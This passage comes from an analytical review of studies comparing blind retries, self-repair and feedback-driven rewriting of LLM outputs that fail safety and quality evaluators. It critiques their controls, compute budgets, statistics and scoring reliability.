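The effect is largest when many drafts have true scores near the threshold. In Verma and colleagues' study, scores had a mean of 7.45 and a standard deviation of 0.44, with a threshold of 7.0. Much of that spread must reflect differences between the outputs, but some could be noise. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, and both the noise and the true scores were normally distributed, differences between outputs would account for 54% of the variance. A draft that scored 6.7 would then have an expected true score of 7.45 − 0.54 × 0.75, or about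 7.05, and would pass a re-scoring slightly more than half the time. The 0.3 is an assumption, and a smaller value would shrink the effect. Including an arm that scores the same drafts again would show how large the effect is.

The same issue affects revisions outside safety. In a simulation of academic peer review, *LLM-REVal* (2025) took papers that language model reviewers had rejected, revised them using the reviews and resubmitted them. The average score rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for papers by people and from 5.79 to 6.09 for papers by language models. The revisions may have improved the papers, but unchanged papers would probably also have scored higher on a second review, because the simulation had selected papers with low scores.

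Setting the judge's temperature to zero doesn't remove all the noise in its scores. An unchanged text will then get nearly the same score each time, but changing a few unimportant words can still move the score across the threshold. With such a judge, the re-score arm should include lightly paraphrased drafts as well as exact copies. Averaging several scores also reduces noise, but it won't correct a judge that is consistently too lenient.

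### The arms of a good experiment

Each arm in the table starts from the same failing drafts. Most differ from their comparison arm in one main respect, so it is fairly clear what causes a difference in their results.

| Arm | What happens to the failing draft | Compare with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | The system blocks it | None | Baseline |
| Re-score | The evaluator scores it again | Filter | Passes caused by scoring noise |
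| Blind retry | The generator writes a new draft from the original prompt | Re-score | The value of a new draft |
| Best-of-N | The generator writes N new drafts and the system delivers the top-scoring one | Blind retry | Choosing the best score instead of the first pass |
| Revise-only | The generator revises it without a report | Blind retry | Working from the old draft instead of starting again |
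| Irrelevant report | The generator revises it using a report on another draft | Revise-only | The effect of receiving any report |
| True report | The generator revises it using its own report | Irrelevant report | The information in the report |
| Rewriter without report | A different model revises it | Revise-only | The change of reviser |
| Rewriter with report | A different model revises it using the true report | Rewriter without report | The value of the report to the rewriter |

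If all arms revise the same drafts, differences in drafting can't be mistaken for differences in revising. In part of their study, Jiang and colleagues gave pairs of models identical first drafts to revise. The arms also need the same prompts, evaluator, threshold and sampling settings, except for the feature being tested.

An irrelevant report should match the true one in length, format and number of complaints. It serves as a placebo, but it can make revision worse because the model may follow it. Suppose revision succeeds 60% of the time with the true report, 50% with no report (revise-only) and 35% with an irrelevant one. The success rate is 25 points higher with the true report than with the irrelevant one, but adding true reports to a revise-only system raises it by only 10 points, so an experiment needs both comparisons. In work on agents, researchers have used irrelevant explanations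 to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of a block, and several have used revise-only arms for text.

The true report can also vary in more than one way. According to *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), studies of refinement tend to change the critic, the content of the criticism, the roles and the wording all at once. Its own machine translation study fixes the score, the main issue and the recommendation, and varies only the form of the feedback or the amount of detail. A similar design could test whether a safety report works better as a list or as an explanation.

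### Equal budgets

Revision often uses more compute than the method it is compared with. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) counts seven model calls in three rounds of Self-Refine, one for the first answer and two for each round of criticism and rewriting. It therefore compares refinement with taking the most common of several independent answers, using the same number of tokens, and reports that repeated sampling did better for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Voting suits questions with a short final answer, but two safe replies to a medical question may share hardly any wording, so the equivalent for safety would be blind retry or best-of-N with the same compute.

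If each arm gets three attempts, the arm that revises its answers uses more tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) than the arm that retries blind. Suppose the prompt has 200 tokens, each answer has 400 and a report has 150. A blind retry uses 1,200 tokens, because the model reads the prompt and writes an answer, and the evaluator then reads both. A revision uses 1,900, because it also involves writing the report, and the reviser reads the old answer and the report as well as the prompt. Three revisions use 5,700 tokens, nearly as many as the 6,000 used by five blind retries.

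Delay can differ even when token counts match. The system can write five blind retries at the same time if it has the capacity, whereas each revision must wait for the report on the previous one. The price can also differ, since many providers charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. Jiang and colleagues gave every model up to eight revisions and noted that the token costs could differ. Using the same revision limit is reasonable for comparing revisers with one another, but it wouldn't be enough for comparing revision with retrying.

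Results are best presented as a curve for each method across several budgets, because a single budget can favor either side. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that true quality under best-of-N can rise and then fall as N, the number of drafts, increases. A researcher who tested only a very large N could conclude that open-loop methods work badly, when a smaller N would have worked well.

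### Paired tests and multiple domains

Because every draft goes through every arm, the analysis can compare the arms draft by draft. Suppose 200 failing drafts go through both blind retry and revision with a report. Both methods succeed on 100 drafts and both fail on 60. Revision alone succeeds on 28 and retry alone on 12, so the success rates are 64% for revision and 56% for retry. McNemar's test uses only the 40 drafts on which the methods disagree. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 about 1.7% of the time. A test that treated the two arms as unrelated groups would give about 10% and could miss the difference.

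A fair comparison must also avoid treating related measurements as independent. Kumar and colleagues kept all the requirements from one response together when they calculated uncertainty, because one bad edit can break several at once. Votes from several judges on the same text aren't independent either. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 response pairs, each with votes from ten judges. In up to 28% of the sets, counting every vote as separate evidence produced a significant difference that disappeared when each pair counted once. With nine arms, some of the many possible comparisons will also look significant by chance. Jiang and colleagues used Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard as the number of tests grows.

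Researchers need to test more than one kind of task, because the same method can help on one and hurt on another. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, simply telling a model to revise improved instruction following but hurt arithmetic. The overall average also depends on which domains produce the failures. Verma and colleagues tested six domains, but code generation and legal questions supplied 304 of the 426 failing drafts, while education supplied only 14. Researchers should report each domain separately and collect enough failing drafts in each, which may require many more prompts in domains where models seldom fail.

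## What did the direct comparison find?

In the one study that compares the two approaches under these names, more failing outputs passed after revision with feedback than after blind retries. Verma and colleagues report that 96.9% passed after a separate model rewrote them using feedback, against 49.1% after blind retries. But that comparison also changes the model, and the rewriter's answers were less useful. When the original models revised their own drafts using feedback, 60.3% passed. That gain of 11.2 percentage points over retrying is the fairer estimate of what feedback adds, although feedback may not account for all of it.

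The researchers built the system they tested, and their company, Responsible AI Labs, offers the scoring commercially. This makes the choice of controls and scoring rules more important, although such ties are common in guardrail research and don't make the results wrong.

### How the experiment worked

The table describes RAIL Guard's eight dimensions, paraphrasing *RAIL Score Python SDK*, the company's documentation for programmers. The last column shows how Verma and colleagues grouped the dimensions after seeing which ones models failed.

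| Dimension | What the evaluator looks for | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Equal treatment of different groups, without stereotypes | Fixable |
| Safety | No harmful or toxic content | Fixable |
| Reliability | Accurate facts, consistency, suitable uncertainty | Fixable |
| Privacy | Protection of personal data | Fixable |
| User Impact | Real value to the user, at the right level of detail and in the right tone | Fixable |
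| Transparency | Clear reasoning and honesty about limitations | Structural |
| Accountability | Reasoning that a reader can trace, with stated assumptions | Structural |
| Inclusivity | Accessible and culturally aware language | Structural |

The overall score combines the eight scores. Developers can choose the weights, which are equal by default according to Responsible AI Labs' *RAIL Score JavaScript/TypeScript SDK*. The experiment used a threshold of 7.0, where the company's labels change from "Needs improvement" to "Good".

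Verma and colleagues report a convergence rate on "all eight dimensions" but don't define it. The 7.0 threshold almost certainly applies to the overall score, as it does in the documentation's example of the rewriting loop. They report a 93.0% failure rate for Transparency, so at most 7% of outputs could have scored 7.0 or more on every dimension, yet 90% passed the check.

The 1,200 prompts covered six domains and included both ambiguous edge cases and deliberate attacks. They were given to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the 4,276 outputs that the evaluator scored, 426 failed. GPT-5.2 had a failure rate of 17.0%, compared with 9.4% for GPT-5.3.

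On all four models, responses to edge cases failed more often than responses to attacks. The researchers conclude that the main risk in everyday use comes from ambiguous questions. The difference may also arise because models often refuse an obvious attack, and a polite refusal may score well on most of the eight dimensions.

Each of the 426 failing drafts then went through three arms, with up to three attempts in each. The first was blind retry. In the second, a dedicated safety-tuned model rewrote the draft using the evaluator's feedback. In the third, the original model repaired its own draft. An earlier version of the *RAIL Score Python SDK* documentation gives an example of such feedback: a Fairness score of 2.0, the explanation "Age-based stereotyping", and a list of issues to fix.

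### The results

The counts in brackets follow from the percentages.

| Measure | Blind retry | Separate rewriter | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence on all eight dimensions | 49.1% (209) | 96.9% (413) | 60.3% (257) |
| Convergence on the five fixable dimensions | 79.8% (340) | 96.9% (413) | 86.6% (369) |
| Average final score, out of 10 | 6.72 | 7.24 | 6.71 |
| Average utility, out of 5 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.78 |

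The blind retry results show how much harder the failing prompts were than the rest. First drafts passed 90% of the time. If every prompt had a 90% chance of passing on each attempt, three retries would have produced a passing draft for 99.9% of the failures. They did so for about half, which is consistent with a 20% chance per attempt. Most of the failures therefore came from prompts on which the models tend to fail repeatedly, where feedback has the best chance of beating another draft.

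Assuming again that the chance of passing is the same on every attempt, self-repair passed about 27% of the time per attempt and the rewriter about 69%. The difference is large, but the rewriter arm changed the model and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model works under) as well as adding feedback. A model trained to write cautious, well-qualified text might score above 7.0 when rewriting most of these drafts, even without feedback. The experiment can't rule this out, because no arm gave the rewriter a draft without a report.

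### How much did feedback add?

Self-repair and blind retry use the same model, so the difference between them is a better guide to the value of feedback. Self-repair rescued 48 more of the 426 drafts than blind retry did, which is unlikely to be luck. Treating the drafts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 18 percentage points. On the five fixable dimensions, the difference is 6.8 points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 12. The true intervals are probably a little different, since the same drafts went through both arms and several drafts may answer the same prompt.

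These two arms still differed in more than the feedback. The self-repairing model could reread its draft, while the retrying model started over. The self-repairing model may also have had different instructions. When developers use RAIL Guard with their own model, the service supplies a system prompt and user prompt for the revision. If the experiment used these prompts, some of the 11.2 points could come from the system prompt's instruction to write responsibly and qualify claims carefully. The study had no revise-only arm to test this.

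The arms also had equal numbers of attempts, but not equal computing. In the invented example in the previous section, three revisions with a report used almost as many tokens as five blind retries. At a constant 20% chance per attempt, four retries would rescue 59% of the drafts and five would rescue 67%, compared with 60.3% for three rounds of self-repair. The real figures for retries would be lower, because the prompts left after three failures are the hardest. Still, a developer with enough computing for five retries might find that they work about as well as self-repair, and could run all five at once.

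Strangely, self-repair got more drafts over the threshold than blind retry did, but its final average score was no higher (6.71, against 6.72 for blind retry). Since every accepted draft scored at least 7.0, the 169 drafts that still failed after self-repair must have averaged 6.27 or less, and the 217 that still failed after blind retry must have averaged 6.45 or less.

Part of the explanation may be that the drafts self-repair failed to fix were the worst to begin with. But if self-repair had improved the answers in general, its average should have been higher than blind retry's. It may have raised borderline drafts just past 7.0 while making some others worse, in which case the convergence rate overstates the improvement in quality.

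### What happened to the failures

Of the 426 drafts that went through self-repair, 169 were not rescued, and 21 of those ended with a lower score than they started with. Verma and colleagues report a regression rate of 12.4%, which is the share of the 169 failures that got worse. A developer deciding whether to switch self-repair on needs the share of all 426 drafts that got worse, which is about 5%.

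The damage from these 21 is also easy to limit. The company's software returns the best-scoring version from the loop, so if that comparison included the original draft, the system would never deliver a revision with a lower overall score. Regressions are harder to catch when the overall score rises. A revision could gain two points for Transparency, lose one for Reliability and count as a success. An average over eight dimensions can't show such side effects, but Kumar and colleagues found many when they checked requirements one at a time.

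Most of the 169 failures were near misses in another sense, because they passed when the three structural dimensions were left out. Self-repair got 369 drafts past the threshold on the five fixable dimensions but only 257 past it on all eight, so this was true of at least 112 failures, or about two-thirds.

Code generation and legal questions supplied 71% of the failing drafts, so the overall convergence rates mostly reflect how well each method handled those two domains. Customer support supplied 22 drafts and education 14, which Verma and colleagues acknowledge is too few for firm conclusions. For example, if a method fixed seven of the 14 education drafts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from 23% to 77%.

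Code that fails the evaluation may not be irresponsible in any ordinary sense. A short function that works may state no assumptions, discuss no limitations and contain no language that could be more or less inclusive. If the evaluator marks it down for these omissions, a revision can pass by adding comments, and whether they improve the code depends on who is reading it.

### Fixable and structural dimensions

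The three structural dimensions had far higher failure rates than the rest, at 93.0% for Transparency, 92.8% for Accountability and 82.5% for Inclusivity. Verma and colleagues argue that revising the output can't solve these problems because current models have no built-in way to attribute claims to sources, keep an audit trail or represent a range of perspectives. They recommend retrieval (giving the model documents to draw on) for Transparency, explicit disclosure that the author is an AI for Accountability, and more diverse training data for Inclusivity.

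This argument is convincing for sources. A model that wrote a legal answer from memory can't accurately identify which document it used, and requiring citations may lead it to fabricate them. Reporting the fixable dimensions separately is also sensible, because it avoids penalising a method for failing to do the impossible.

The rewriter's results are hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. By revising text, it reached 96.9% on the overall score, which includes the three structural dimensions. It may have raised the structural scores, which would mean that revision can fix them after all. Or it may have raised the other five scores enough for the average to pass anyway. If the structural dimensions averaged 6.0, the other five would need to average 7.6. The scores for each dimension after rewriting would show which explanation is right.

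The first explanation is at least possible under the company's definitions. A writer can state an assumption, admit a limitation and use accessible language in a second draft, and the proposed remedy for Accountability is a single sentence disclosing that an AI wrote the text. The distinction may reflect what this evaluator rewards, and what models write when nobody asks for these features, more than a limit on what revision can achieve.

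Leaving out the structural dimensions also raises convergence more for blind retry, which uses no feedback, than for self-repair (30.7 points versus 26.3). Some of the resulting successes may have needed no remediation. For example, a draft that averages 7.3 on the five fixable dimensions and 6.2 on the other three has an overall score of 6.9, so it enters the experiment as a failure even though it already passes on the five.

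Verma and colleagues don't report how many of the 426 drafts already passed on the fixable dimensions before any revision. If 300 did, returning every draft unchanged would give 70% convergence on those dimensions. Blind retry's 79.8% would then be a net gain of 40 drafts, and self-repair's 86.6% a net gain of 69. Self-repair's lead of 29 drafts would be the same whatever the starting number, but its 86.6% would be much less impressive against a baseline of 70%.

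### What the scores measure

The study is better evidence about improving mediocre answers than about making dangerous ones safe, because very few of the drafts that the three methods repaired were dangerous. Only 0.9% of outputs, about 38 of the 4,276, failed on Safety. Even if all 38 were among the 426 failing drafts, at least nine in ten of those drafts would still have entered remediation with an acceptable Safety score. The software also does not rewrite outputs with an average score below 3.0, which it classes as too harmful to regenerate.

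Passing the overall threshold does not guarantee safety either. An answer that scored 3.0 for Safety, which the company labels "Poor", would still pass with 7.0 overall if it averaged 7.6 on the other seven dimensions. The documentation shows how developers can guard against this by giving Safety more weight or its own minimum score. A convergence rate calculated with either change would be more relevant to anyone deploying a medical or legal assistant.

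The same scoring system wrote the feedback and decided whether the revision passed, which may favour the closed-loop arms. The comparison also had no arm that scored the original outputs again without revising them, so some of the passes in every arm may come from noise in the scoring.

One of the study's results suggests that the scores are quite sensitive to the scoring method. Across the outputs, scores from RAIL Guard's fast basic mode and its more thorough deep mode had a correlation of only 0.456, so one mode's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the other's. Verma and colleagues take this to mean that the modes pick up complementary information, but one or both could equally be noisy. If the modes had the same average, 7.45, and the same spread, a draft that scored 6.9 in one would be expected to score about 7.2 in the other and pass.

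The comparison lacks evidence that people agree with either mode. The eight dimensions come from *RAIL in the Wild* (Verma, Prasun and colleagues, 2025), which applied them to a dataset of values that Claude expressed in 308,210 conversations. Reviewers matched each value to one or more dimensions, and a dimension's score depended on how often its values appeared. Fairness and Transparency both scored 5.22, apparently because the same values, such as clarity and accuracy, counted towards both. The 2026 study puts Fairness in the fixable group and Transparency in the structural one.

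That earlier method counted values rather than judging individual answers, so its weaknesses don't carry over directly to RAIL Guard. But the earlier paper acknowledges that the dimensions overlap, although it was the natural place to show that they measure separate things. It describes the scoring method as "Under Development" and leaves comparison with human ratings to future work. A year later, the RAIL Guard study lists possible bias in its evaluator as a limitation and also calls for a study comparing its scores with expert judgment.

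### The price of passing

The rewriter's convergence rate came with a considerable loss of utility. GPT-5.2 rated the rewriter's answers 3.65 out of 5 for utility on average, compared with 4.74 for blind retry and 4.78 for self-repair. Verma and colleagues report a loss of 22.3%, which implies a baseline of about 4.70, presumably the original drafts' average. If so, the drafts that failed the check were already very useful, and the rewriter made them only moderately useful.

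User Impact, one of the eight dimensions, is supposed to measure much the same quality. Either the evaluator didn't detect that the rewritten answers were less useful, or it did and higher scores on other dimensions made up for it. In both cases, using the overall score didn't prevent a loss in the quality users would probably care about most.

The rewriter may not have received the user's question. In the documentation's example, the developer sends it only the text to improve, the threshold and the number of attempts. Without the question, a model can easily remove the part of the text that answers it, such as the dose in the paracetamol example.

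The choice of judge could also have exaggerated the gap, because GPT-5.2 was both the judge and one of the four models under test. If each model wrote a similar number of outputs, GPT-5.2 wrote about four in ten of the failing drafts, and the two OpenAI models together wrote about two-thirds. In the retry and self-repair arms, GPT-5.2 was therefore often rating its own work or that of the other OpenAI model, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that judges tend to overrate related models. This seems unlikely to explain a whole point on a five-point scale, but a judge from another company would have been a better choice.

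The evidence on utility is more reassuring for self-repair. Verma and colleagues report no significant loss compared with blind retry (p = 0.177), and self-repair's average score was slightly higher. A non-significant result can't prove that the two methods are equally good, and the test doesn't measure self-repair's effect on the original drafts. Both averages were close to the maximum of 5, so the scale had little room to show an improvement.

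These averages don't show how much blocking the drafts that never pass reduces usefulness. The next table counts each blocked request as a 1 under both definitions of convergence, assuming that the answers that passed were as useful as the average for their arm.

| Blocking rule | Blind retry | Separate rewriter | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block if the overall score is below 7.0 | 2.84 | 3.57 | 3.28 |
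| Block if the draft fails on the five fixable dimensions | 3.98 | 3.57 | 4.27 |

The rewriter is the most useful method under the first rule, despite its weaker answers, because it leaves so few requests unanswered, but it comes last under the second. Self-repair scores higher than blind retry in both rows, by 0.44 and 0.29 points. So a developer's choice between the rewriter and self-repair depends heavily on whether an answer with a low Transparency score is bad enough to withhold.

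Verma and colleagues recommend the rewriter for high-stakes uses, and self-repair for uses where safety and utility both matter. The case for the rewriter would be stronger if it had removed more real dangers rather than raised more scores. In medicine or law, a vague answer can do harm too. A developer might do better to try self-repair first and use the rewriter only on drafts that still fail, though the study didn't test this combination.

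For high-traffic services, they suggest checking only the outputs on which the evaluator is least confident. The failure rate was 26.2% in the least confident quarter and 0.56% in the most confident, and the least confident quarter contained about two-thirds of all failures. Checking fewer outputs would save money, but these rates show only that the evaluator's confidence predicts its own verdicts. An answer that it confidently misjudges would reach the user unchecked.

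A third experiment applied the system to agents' tool calls, where the results were different enough to need separate treatment.

### What the public data could settle

Nobody appears to have replicated the study yet. In late July 2026, its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, had no comments or linked models, which isn't surprising for such a recent paper.

The researchers have released the prompts and, they say, all the evaluation scores from the three experiments. If the release includes the score for each dimension before remediation, anyone could count how many of the 426 drafts already passed on the five fixable dimensions. The same scores for the rewritten texts would show whether the rewriter improved Transparency, Accountability and Inclusivity or only compensated for them. The scores can't replace the missing revise-only arm, which would require running the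 models again without a report and counting how many drafts they still fixed.

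## Does the content of the feedback matter, or only being told to revise?

Verma and colleagues' study had no revise-only arm, so it couldn't show whether the content of the feedback helped or only the instruction to revise. Kumar and colleagues included such an arm and found that accurate reports improved answers, though sometimes by only a few points more than a bare instruction to revise. Reports full of false complaints made answers worse, on one task far worse than the bare instruction did. The tasks were instruction following, question answering and arithmetic, and none concerned safety.

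### What each arm received

In every arm, a small model (Llama-3.1-8B or, for some of the instruction-following tasks, Qwen3-14B) revised its own answers. Except in the revise-only control, it also received a report from an uninformed judge, an informed judge or the scoring program, whose report was perfect.

| Task | What the uninformed judge saw | What the informed judge also saw | What the perfect report contained |
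|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instruction following) | The response | The instruction | Every failed requirement |
| HaluEval QA (question answering) | The question and the answer | The source text | That the answer was wrong |
| GSM8K (school maths) | The worked solution | The problem | That the answer was wrong |

Gemini 2.5 Flash served as both judges, using the same prompt and examining each answer three times. If a report listed no faults, the answer stayed unchanged. The revise-only control received no verdict, so it also revised answers that were already correct. This puts it at a disadvantage to a real remediation system, which revises only the outputs that fail a check.

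### Instruction following

The main test used 1,080 responses to IFEval prompts, which had 1,664 requirements in all, such as a length or a keyword. The responses met 84% of these requirements before revision. In the last three rows, the number of requirements fixed is derived from the other figures.

| Report | Requirements fixed | Requirements broken | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
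| Uninformed judge | 90 | 331 | −14.5 |
| None (revise-only) | 98 | 56 | +2.5 |
| Informed judge, labels only | 93 | 78 | +0.9 |
| Informed judge, free text | 128 | 64 | +3.8 |
| Perfect list | 111 | 13 | +5.9 |

The uninformed judge's reports barely changed how many requirements the models fixed, but they multiplied the number broken by six.

The bare instruction to revise worked fairly well because the models still had the original prompt and could reread the requirements to find some of their own mistakes. This control therefore measures the benefit of rereading the requirements.

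The perfect list led to only about 13 more fixes than the bare instruction. Around 265 requirements had failed at the start, and the models fixed roughly 42% of them with the list and 37% without it. Jiang and colleagues also found that exact feedback doesn't guarantee a correct revision. The list helped more by reducing the number of requirements the models broke, since they revised only the 236 responses that contained a failure. A remediation system would also send back only failing responses in its revise-only arm, so that arm would probably break fewer than 56 requirements and finish closer to the perfect list.

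The informed judge outperformed the bare instruction by 1.3 points. Kumar and colleagues don't claim this is a real advantage, because it disappeared on a subset of 300 responses, where the bare instruction gained 5.9 points in one round and the informed judge gained 4.8.

The difference between good and bad reports grew when the loop ran for three rounds on that subset. With the uninformed judge, the pass rate fell from 85.1% to 73.1%, then 70.6%, then 68.3%. With the informed judge, it rose to about 92.6%, close to the perfect list's 93.1%. The bare instruction ended at 89.9%, about a point lower than after the first round. The informed judge needed three readings of each response to do this well. With one reading, it ended at 87.4%, below the bare instruction.

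### Scores, labels and explanations

The researchers also varied the form of the informed judge's report on the same 300 responses. A score from 1 to 5 raised the pass rate by 3.6 points, 2.3 points less than the bare instruction did. The judge gave full marks to 192 of the 298 responses it scored, so most scores indicated no problem, and the lower scores didn't specify what was wrong.

Labels naming the failed requirements did worse still, with a gain of 1.3 points. A free-text explanation gained 5.9, the same as the bare instruction, and the perfect list gained 7.4. The judge's labels wrongly marked as failed 60% of the requirements that a response had met, compared with 52% for its free text. Those percentages are rough, because the researchers used a table of keywords to match each free-text complaint to a requirement.

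A developer can't assume that a more detailed or structured report will work better. The wording may matter even when the judgment stays the same. *Feedback as an Interface* found in its translation experiments that reorganising or shortening a critique changed how models revised.

### Arithmetic and question answering

The next table gives the change in percentage points after one round on 300 items per task. It includes a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers added after their planned experiments.

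| Report | IFEval | HaluEval QA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed Gemini | −12.0 | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| Uninformed Claude | −9.2 | −7.3 | −3.7 |
| None (revise-only) | +5.9 | −3.0 | −19.3 |
| Informed Gemini | +4.8 | +1.3 | −2.0 |
| Informed Claude | +7.1 | +15.7 | +5.7 |
| Perfect report | +7.4 | +4.7 | +3.0 |

The bare instruction to revise did the most harm on GSM8K, where it broke 69 of the 265 solutions that had been correct. The net loss was 58, so it must also have fixed 11 of the 35 wrong ones. In terms of p_cw, the chance that a revision corrects a wrong output, and p_cc, the chance that a correct output stays correct, revising *W* wrong outputs and *C* correct ones changes the number correct by

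*W* × p_cw − *C* × (1 − p_cc).

With 265 correct solutions and 35 wrong ones, revising all of them helps only if the chance of repairing a wrong solution is at least 7.6 times the chance of breaking a correct one. Here the chance of repairing a wrong solution was 31%, and the chance of breaking a correct one was 26%.

For remediation, the results for the 35 wrong solutions are more informative than the average. Revision after the perfect report, which contained only the verdict that the answer was wrong, fixed nine of them, about as many as the 11 fixed after the bare instruction to revise. The perfect report's advantage came entirely from leaving correct solutions alone. Revision after feedback from the informed Gemini judge fixed 23, more than twice as many as either, but the judge also sent back correct solutions, and 29 of those became wrong.

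The explanation helped the model correct wrong answers, even though overall accuracy fell in the informed Gemini arm. Using the answer key to choose which solutions to revise, and Gemini to write the reports, would have raised accuracy from 88% to 96% with the same 23 repairs. Kumar and colleagues didn't test this combination, and a deployed system has no answer key. But their figures suggest that a system could use its most accurate check to decide whether to revise, and a different evaluator to explain what is wrong.

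Claude's results are further evidence that content matters. Its informed reports improved performance on all three tasks, and did so again in two repeat runs. On question answering and arithmetic, the reports helped much more than a perfect verdict with no explanation. Part of this gain may come from the judge supplying the answer, since a capable judge that has read the source text can state the missing fact. That would still be useful in a real system, but it isn't quite the same as helping a model find its own mistake.

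Kumar and colleagues suggest that being told only to revise hurt the model's arithmetic because it had nothing further to check. A model can check a response against a list of requirements, but it has no similar reference for a finished calculation, so the instruction to revise may just lead it to change its answer. They haven't tested this explanation directly.

The old draft may itself make revisions worse. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it repeatedly refined its solutions to reasoning problems. By contrast, taking the most common of several independent answers steadily improved accuracy. The model was chosen because it was among those most affected by errors in their context, so others may decline less.

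Other work on reasoning is more favourable to critique. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that an explicit self-critique step improved refinement in most of its settings, and attributes the gain to the critique rather than the extra text. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) found that vague requests for improvement often stopped helping, or lowered quality, after a few turns, while specific requests reliably changed the aspect they targeted.

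### How far report precision explains the results

Kumar and colleagues' explanation centres on *report precision*, the share of a judge's complaints that identify a real fault. On GSM8K, the informed Gemini judge, which could see the problem, had a precision of only 0.199, against 0.139 for the uninformed one. About four in five of the informed judge's complaints were false, and each gave the model a reason to change something correct.

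This fits the IFEval results, where the arms differed much more in what they broke than in what they fixed. But the evidence for a general rule is limited. The researchers wrote down predictions before running these experiments and others on different aspects of judging, and split the predictions into separately testable clauses. Of the 81 clauses they tested, 32 met the numerical threshold they had set, and 50 went in the predicted direction. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they wrote them.

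Their original prediction about how the IFEval arms would rank was one of those that failed. They noticed the link with precision only after seeing those results, then correctly predicted it for the other two tasks. Each of those rankings had only three arms, so the right order would come up by chance one time in six. The perfect report also ranked first partly because, by definition, it never sends back a correct answer.

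Precision can't be the whole explanation either. Claude's informed reports can't have been more precise than a perfect verdict, yet they produced larger gains on question answering and arithmetic. In another test, the Gemini judge was asked whether a response satisfied every requirement, instead of whether it was good. False complaints about requirements the response had met fell from 55% to 41%, but the revisions were no better. A useful report probably has to be both accurate and informative enough to act on.

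### Earlier tests of critiques and verifier feedback

Several years earlier, *Constitutional AI* (2022) had tested whether critiques were necessary in a safety setting. A model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then revised its answers either directly or after critiquing them. Another model, trained on human judgments of harmlessness, scored the revisions. Critiques generally helped smaller models but made no noticeable difference for large ones.

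The direct revisions had some guidance even without a critique, because the request to revise specified what to remove, such as unethical, dangerous or illegal content. The critique added only an assessment of how the particular answer fell short. In the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, these assessments were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers.

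That is less encouraging than it sounds, because an exaggerated complaint about harm pushes the model towards a more cautious answer, which raises the harmlessness score. The model might also remove useful advice in response, and the score used in this comparison wouldn't measure that loss. IFEval's program, by contrast, counts every requirement that the revised answer breaks because of a false complaint.

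*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared different amounts of feedback with repeated sampling. GPT-4 attempted 100 instances of each of four puzzles, and a program that made no mistakes checked its answers. In the feedback arms, GPT-4 saw all its earlier attempts and had up to 15 rounds. The table gives the percentage of instances GPT-4 solved.

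| Puzzle | One attempt | Told only that it was wrong | Told the first error | Told every error | 15 blind attempts | 25 blind attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (arithmetic) | 5 | 36 | 38 | Not tested | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld (planning) | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from having many guesses and a reliable check. This fairly describes three of the puzzles, where 25 blind attempts did better than any kind of feedback. Blind attempts also use less text, because the prompt doesn't grow. If each attempt and its feedback were together as long as the original prompt, the model would read the equivalent of 120 prompts over 15 rounds of feedback, compared with 25 for 25 blind attempts.

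The conclusion doesn't fit the Blocksworld results. Identifying the first invalid step raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% for 25 blind attempts. With 100 problems, neither gap is likely to be due to chance. The extra detail didn't help in Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same logic but disguises the names. Feedback may be useful only when the model is good enough at the problem to act on it.

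GPT-4 also did badly when it wrote its own feedback on graph colouring, where its success rate fell to 2% from 16% in one attempt. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its error rates are weak evidence about current judges, but Kumar and colleagues found the same kind of failure with uninformed judges.

### Can random feedback help?

A report could also help just by prompting the model to try something different. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, tested this with a placebo, as other researchers have done with agents. Their system, iFlip, edits a text until a classifier changes its label, for example from positive to negative for a film review. It therefore revises only edits that haven't yet changed the label.

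To test feedback about words, the researchers gave the editing model, OLMo2-7B, a list of the words that had most influenced the classifier. As a placebo, they gave it randomly chosen words. Averaged over four tasks, the model succeeded on about 75% of texts with no feedback and 80% with random words. With the influential words, it succeeded on between 75% and 79%, depending on how the researchers identified them, and with its own written comments, it succeeded on 78%. It did slightly better than with random words only when given the classifier's confidence score, succeeding on 81%.

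Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback generally helps, which is true compared with no feedback. But random words worked better than most real reports, so much of the benefit may come from moving the model away from an edit that has already failed. Most of the gain from random words came from one task, which involved the logical relation between two sentences, and on a closely related task they did slightly worse than no feedback. With a larger model, Qwen3-32B, shortening the written comments made them less effective on both tasks, so content probably did matter there.

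An extra round of revision can have a similar effect. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took answers that a model had revised without feedback and revised them again with feedback. Their judge preferred the new versions to the once-revised answers, but it preferred answers revised twice without feedback to the new versions. The same study found that judges often overlook a corrected error, so this result may reflect a preference for polished text rather than a failure of the feedback.

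### When the judge can't see the safety policy

A safety judge often sees the user's request and the answer, but not the developer's standing instructions. Kumar and colleagues imitated this by removing the requirements on format, length, wording and structure from the IFEval prompts before showing them to the judge. Revising answers based on the judge's reports lowered the pass rate by 8.0 points, breaking 66 requirements and fixing 28, and two repeat runs gave nearly the same result. The pass rate was 13.9 points lower than when the models were told only to revise.

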